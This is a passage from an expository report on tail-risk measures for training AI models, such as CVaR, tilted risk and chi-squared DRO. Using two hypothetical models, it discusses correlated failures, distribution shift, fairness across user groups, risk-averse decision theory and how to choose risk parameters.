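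The argument also assumes that failures are independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the losses on any two cases raises the standard deviation of B's total to about 393,000, which makes the gap of 105,000 about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the extreme case, a shared fault affects either every case or none, and B's total has a 1% chance of being 40 million and is otherwise 500,000.

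CVaR computed case by case doesn't reflect this danger, because a randomly drawn case has the same loss distribution whether or not failures are correlated, so the developer has to apply the risk measure to the total. At β = 0.95, the CVaR of B's total is about 903,000 if failures are independent, which is still better than A, but 8.4 million with the shared fault. Correlated failures are therefore a reason to control the tail of daily or yearly totals, which ordinary tail-weighted training does only indirectly.

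Some failures also can't be offset by later successes. If one severe failure would shut down a service, B has a 63% chance of shutting it down within 100 cases. A defender of expected loss can reply that the severe loss should include the value of the service's lost future work. Raising that loss from 40 to just over 50.5 gives A the lower expected loss.

### When the loss understates the harm

*RiskyZoo* (Wong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why minimising average training loss can produce a bad model. The training data may differ from later cases, or the average may not reflect what the developer wants, such as avoiding severe errors. The paper compares five image classifiers with accuracies of 69% to 70%. The mean plus the variance of the loss was 14.4 for Inception and between 4.4 and 6.7 for the other four.

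This is a good reason to look beyond accuracy but a weak argument against using average loss. Inception also had the highest average cross-entropy, 1.83 compared with 1.25 to 1.36 for the others, so a developer comparing average losses would have noticed the problem too.

If the recorded loss understates severe harm, tail weighting helps only when the cases with the largest recorded losses are also the most harmful. Under cross-entropy, a confident mistake about something trivial can have a larger loss than a hesitant mistake about a dangerous drug, and tail weighting would then make training focus more on the trivial mistake.

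### When future cases may differ

Since a sample can miss rare failures, Fröhlich and Williamson suggest that a cautious developer assume a heavier tail than the data show.

Expected utility theory can handle unknown probabilities because, as Holland and Tanabe explain, Leonard Savage showed that a rational agent can average over personal probabilities when no objective ones exist. Suppose a developer thinks the share of severe cases is either 1% or 2%. Model A is better if the developer gives 2% a probability above about 27%, because the expected share then exceeds 1.27%.

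DRO ignores how likely each share is. It selects A whenever the set contains a share above 1.27%, even if the developer considers that share very unlikely. This makes sense for a developer who can't assign probabilities, or who has promised to keep the average loss below a limit for every share in the set, but otherwise it discards useful information.

Tail weighting also helps only with certain kinds of change in the data. Wong and colleagues simulated several kinds on small datasets. In one, the training data contained too many cases from the minority class, and training on CVaR halved the average test loss compared with training on the mean. In another, the label proportions changed, and inverted CVaR, which averages the smallest losses, beat the mean on all but one test measure. A developer therefore needs some idea of whether the cases that are hard now will become more common.

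### When losses fall on different people

Compared with A, B reduces the loss by 0.5 on each of 99 cases and increases it by 39 on the remaining one. A person who faces all 100 cases has a lower total loss with B. But if the same 1% of users suffer every severe failure, they lose 40 per use while other people get the benefit.

The loss distribution over cases is the same in both situations, so the developer has to average each person's losses and compare those averages to tell the situations apart. If severe failures occur at random and everyone uses the system very often, each person's average is close to 0.895, and even the unluckiest user is likely to be better off with B.

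Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, argue that minimizing average loss can also make a disadvantage grow. A small group contributes little to the average, so the model performs badly for it. Some of its members leave, and the next model trains on even fewer of their cases. This can happen even when two groups start out the same size. Suppose a service estimates a single number under squared loss, and the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. The estimate with the lowest average loss is 0. If chance makes one group slightly larger, the estimate moves towards that group's answer, and more of the other group leave. Under the departure rate the paper assumes, only one group eventually remains.

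One paper uses the χ² risk to protect groups that nobody has identified. For a smallest group with share s of the data, it sets the radius, in this report's units, to (1/s − 1)²/2, which is 40.5 for a group of 10%. A smaller radius of (1/s − 1)/2, or 4.5 for the same group, is enough to allow all the weight to move onto that group. CVaR at β = 0.9 also protects a group of 10%.

To test the method, Hashimoto and colleagues trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and standard American English. A thousand crowdworkers then copied tweets using the predictions and rated the system, and the researchers used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. DRO raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay from 70% to 85%. The figures for standard American English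 fell slightly. The crowdworkers only said whether they would continue, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would have stayed.

If the groups are known, the developer can apply CVaR to their average losses. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) connects this approach to two theories of justice. With ten equally weighted groups, β = 0 gives the plain average of the groups' losses, which corresponds to John Harsanyi's impartial observer, who could belong to any of them. At β = 0.8, CVaR averages the losses of the two worst-off groups. From β = 0.9 upwards, it counts only the worst-off group, as in John Rawls's maximin principle.

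An experiment on the Adult census data, with gender as the group, used nine values of the CVaR level β, from 0.1 to 0.9. Higher values reduced both unfairness and accuracy. But with two equally weighted groups, every β from 0.5 upwards gives the loss of the worse-off group, so five of the nine settings had the same objective.

A group's average can hide bad outcomes for some of its members. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) therefore computes CVaR separately within each group in an example about ranking nursery applications from families in different financial circumstances.

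Fairness doesn't settle the choice between A and B. Harsanyi's observer, with an equal chance of being any user, would choose B if the losses measure harm correctly. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their case for DRO is open to the same objections as Rawls's theory, including the charge of extreme risk aversion. They also consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the group that DRO protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination. The majority can also end up worse off. In a test by Wong and colleagues, CVaR gave the lowest loss for the minority and the highest for the majority.

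### Risk aversion beyond the utility scale

Some philosophers reject the axioms themselves. Briggs (2015), reviewing Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, describes the book as a challenge to the view that ideal rationality is risk-neutral. Expected utility theory combines how much a person values each outcome with how likely they think it is. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds the person's attitude to risk.

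This is a form of *rank-dependent utility*, in which an outcome's weight depends on its place in the order from worst to best. B loses at most 40, and with probability 0.99 the result is better than that by 39.5. A function r determines how much that chance of improvement counts:

risk of B = 40 − r(0.99) × 39.5

If r(p) = p, the risk is the mean, 0.895. If r(p) = p², the risk is 1.286 and A is better, even though the losses measure harm correctly. CVaR is the case where r(p) = (p − β)/(1 − β) for p above β and zero below. At β = 0.95, r(0.99) is 0.8 and the risk is 8.4.

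Richard Pettigrew and Briggs both argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. According to Buchak, Pettigrew adds that expected utility theory can represent the preferences in question anyway, and Briggs adds that people lose a valuable way to simplify decisions under Buchak's theory.

Suppose 95% of requests are trivial and neither model loses anything on them, while the other 5% have the usual losses. At β = 0.95, the worst 5% of cases are exactly the non-trivial requests, so CVaR is 1 for A and 0.895 for B, and a developer minimizing CVaR chooses B. If the developer leaves out the trivial requests, CVaR at the same β is 1 for A and 8.4 for B, and the developer chooses A. Under expected utility, requests on which the models perform equally can't affect the choice, so the developer can leave them out.

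Such reversals can also cost money. A developer who chose B for all requests would pay up to 7.4 to switch to A on learning that a request is non-trivial. If switching costs 1, the developer loses 2 on every non-trivial request, compared with 1 if they had chosen A from the start. The developer can avoid this by committing to a plan in advance, but must then follow it even when it later looks wrong.

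Preferences that change in this way are a version of the Allais paradox, in which many people favour a certain gain but switch to the riskier option when both become unlikely. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak, 2017) discusses these preferences and "Dutch books", sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Buchak maintains that risk-averse preferences can be rational. But even someone with r(p) = p² would prefer B for a million independent cases, where B's total is almost certain to be lower.

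### Three remedies

A developer who thinks the mean neglects severe failures can change the loss function, add a constraint or minimise a tail risk.

Changing the loss function is the most direct remedy when the recorded losses understate harm. If the true loss from a severe failure is 60, the developer records 60 and minimises the mean, which then favours A. This makes the relative weight of mild and severe failures explicit, and the mean takes far less data to estimate than a tail risk. But someone has to decide how large a loss to assign to rare disasters, and the new loss doesn't account for correlated failures or for who suffers them.

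A constraint on CVaR suits cases where a law or contract sets a limit. The developer chooses the model with the lowest mean loss among those that meet the limit. At β = 0.95, model B meets a limit of 10 but not a limit of 5. The developer does not give up average performance to reduce CVaR further below the limit, but must reject a model just above it, however low its mean loss.

Minimising a tail risk makes sense when every further reduction in the tail is worth the average performance given up for it. The developer can reduce the tail's influence by including the mean in the objective. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) does this across groups, using a weighted average of the mean and CVaR. The weights need to be chosen carefully because, at β = 0.95, giving CVaR a weight of just 1.4% is enough to make A better than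 B.

### What β, γ and a commit a developer to

Each setting determines how much ordinary losses may rise in exchange for a reduction in severe losses. Suppose a small change to model B lowers the loss on one severe case by one unit and raises the total loss on the ordinary cases. For each risk, the table shows how large that rise can be, in the same units, without increasing the risk. The last two columns show the results with a different severe loss for B or a different share of severe cases.

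| Risk | Model B | Severe loss of 60 | Severe share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tilted, γ = 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| χ², a = 0.02 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| CVaR, β = 0.95 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| Tilted, γ = 0.1 | 52 | 384 | 52 |
| CVaR, β = 0.99 | no limit | no limit | 111 |

Under tilted risk, the increase in ordinary losses that the developer would accept for a lighter tail grows with the size of the severe loss. Under the χ² risk, it grows as severe cases become rarer. Under CVaR at β = 0.95, it hardly changes in these examples. At β = 0.99, the worst 1% of B's cases are all severe, so the developer would accept any increase that keeps the ordinary losses below the severe loss.

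Holland and Tanabe note that the choice of how much average performance to give up for a lighter tail is often subjective, and that precise thresholds are hard to pin down. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* argues that an AI agent acting as its user's proxy calls for a different approach to risk than one that is more like an off-the-shelf tool. Asking users may not give a clear answer. The abstract for Thoma's Global Priorities Institute talk, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that people's attitudes to small and large gambles tend to be inconsistent, and that expected utility theory doesn't identify which attitude they should change.

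A developer can first decide how much ordinary loss to accept per unit of severe loss avoided, then set the parameter to match. On model B, a limit of at most five units corresponds to β = 0.79 for CVaR, γ = 0.041 for tilted risk or a = 0.073 for the χ² risk. With these settings, if the severe loss is 60, the limit stays at 5 under CVaR and the χ² risk but rises to about 11 under tilted risk. If only 0.1% of cases are severe, it stays near 5 under CVaR and tilted risk but rises to about 13 under the χ² risk.
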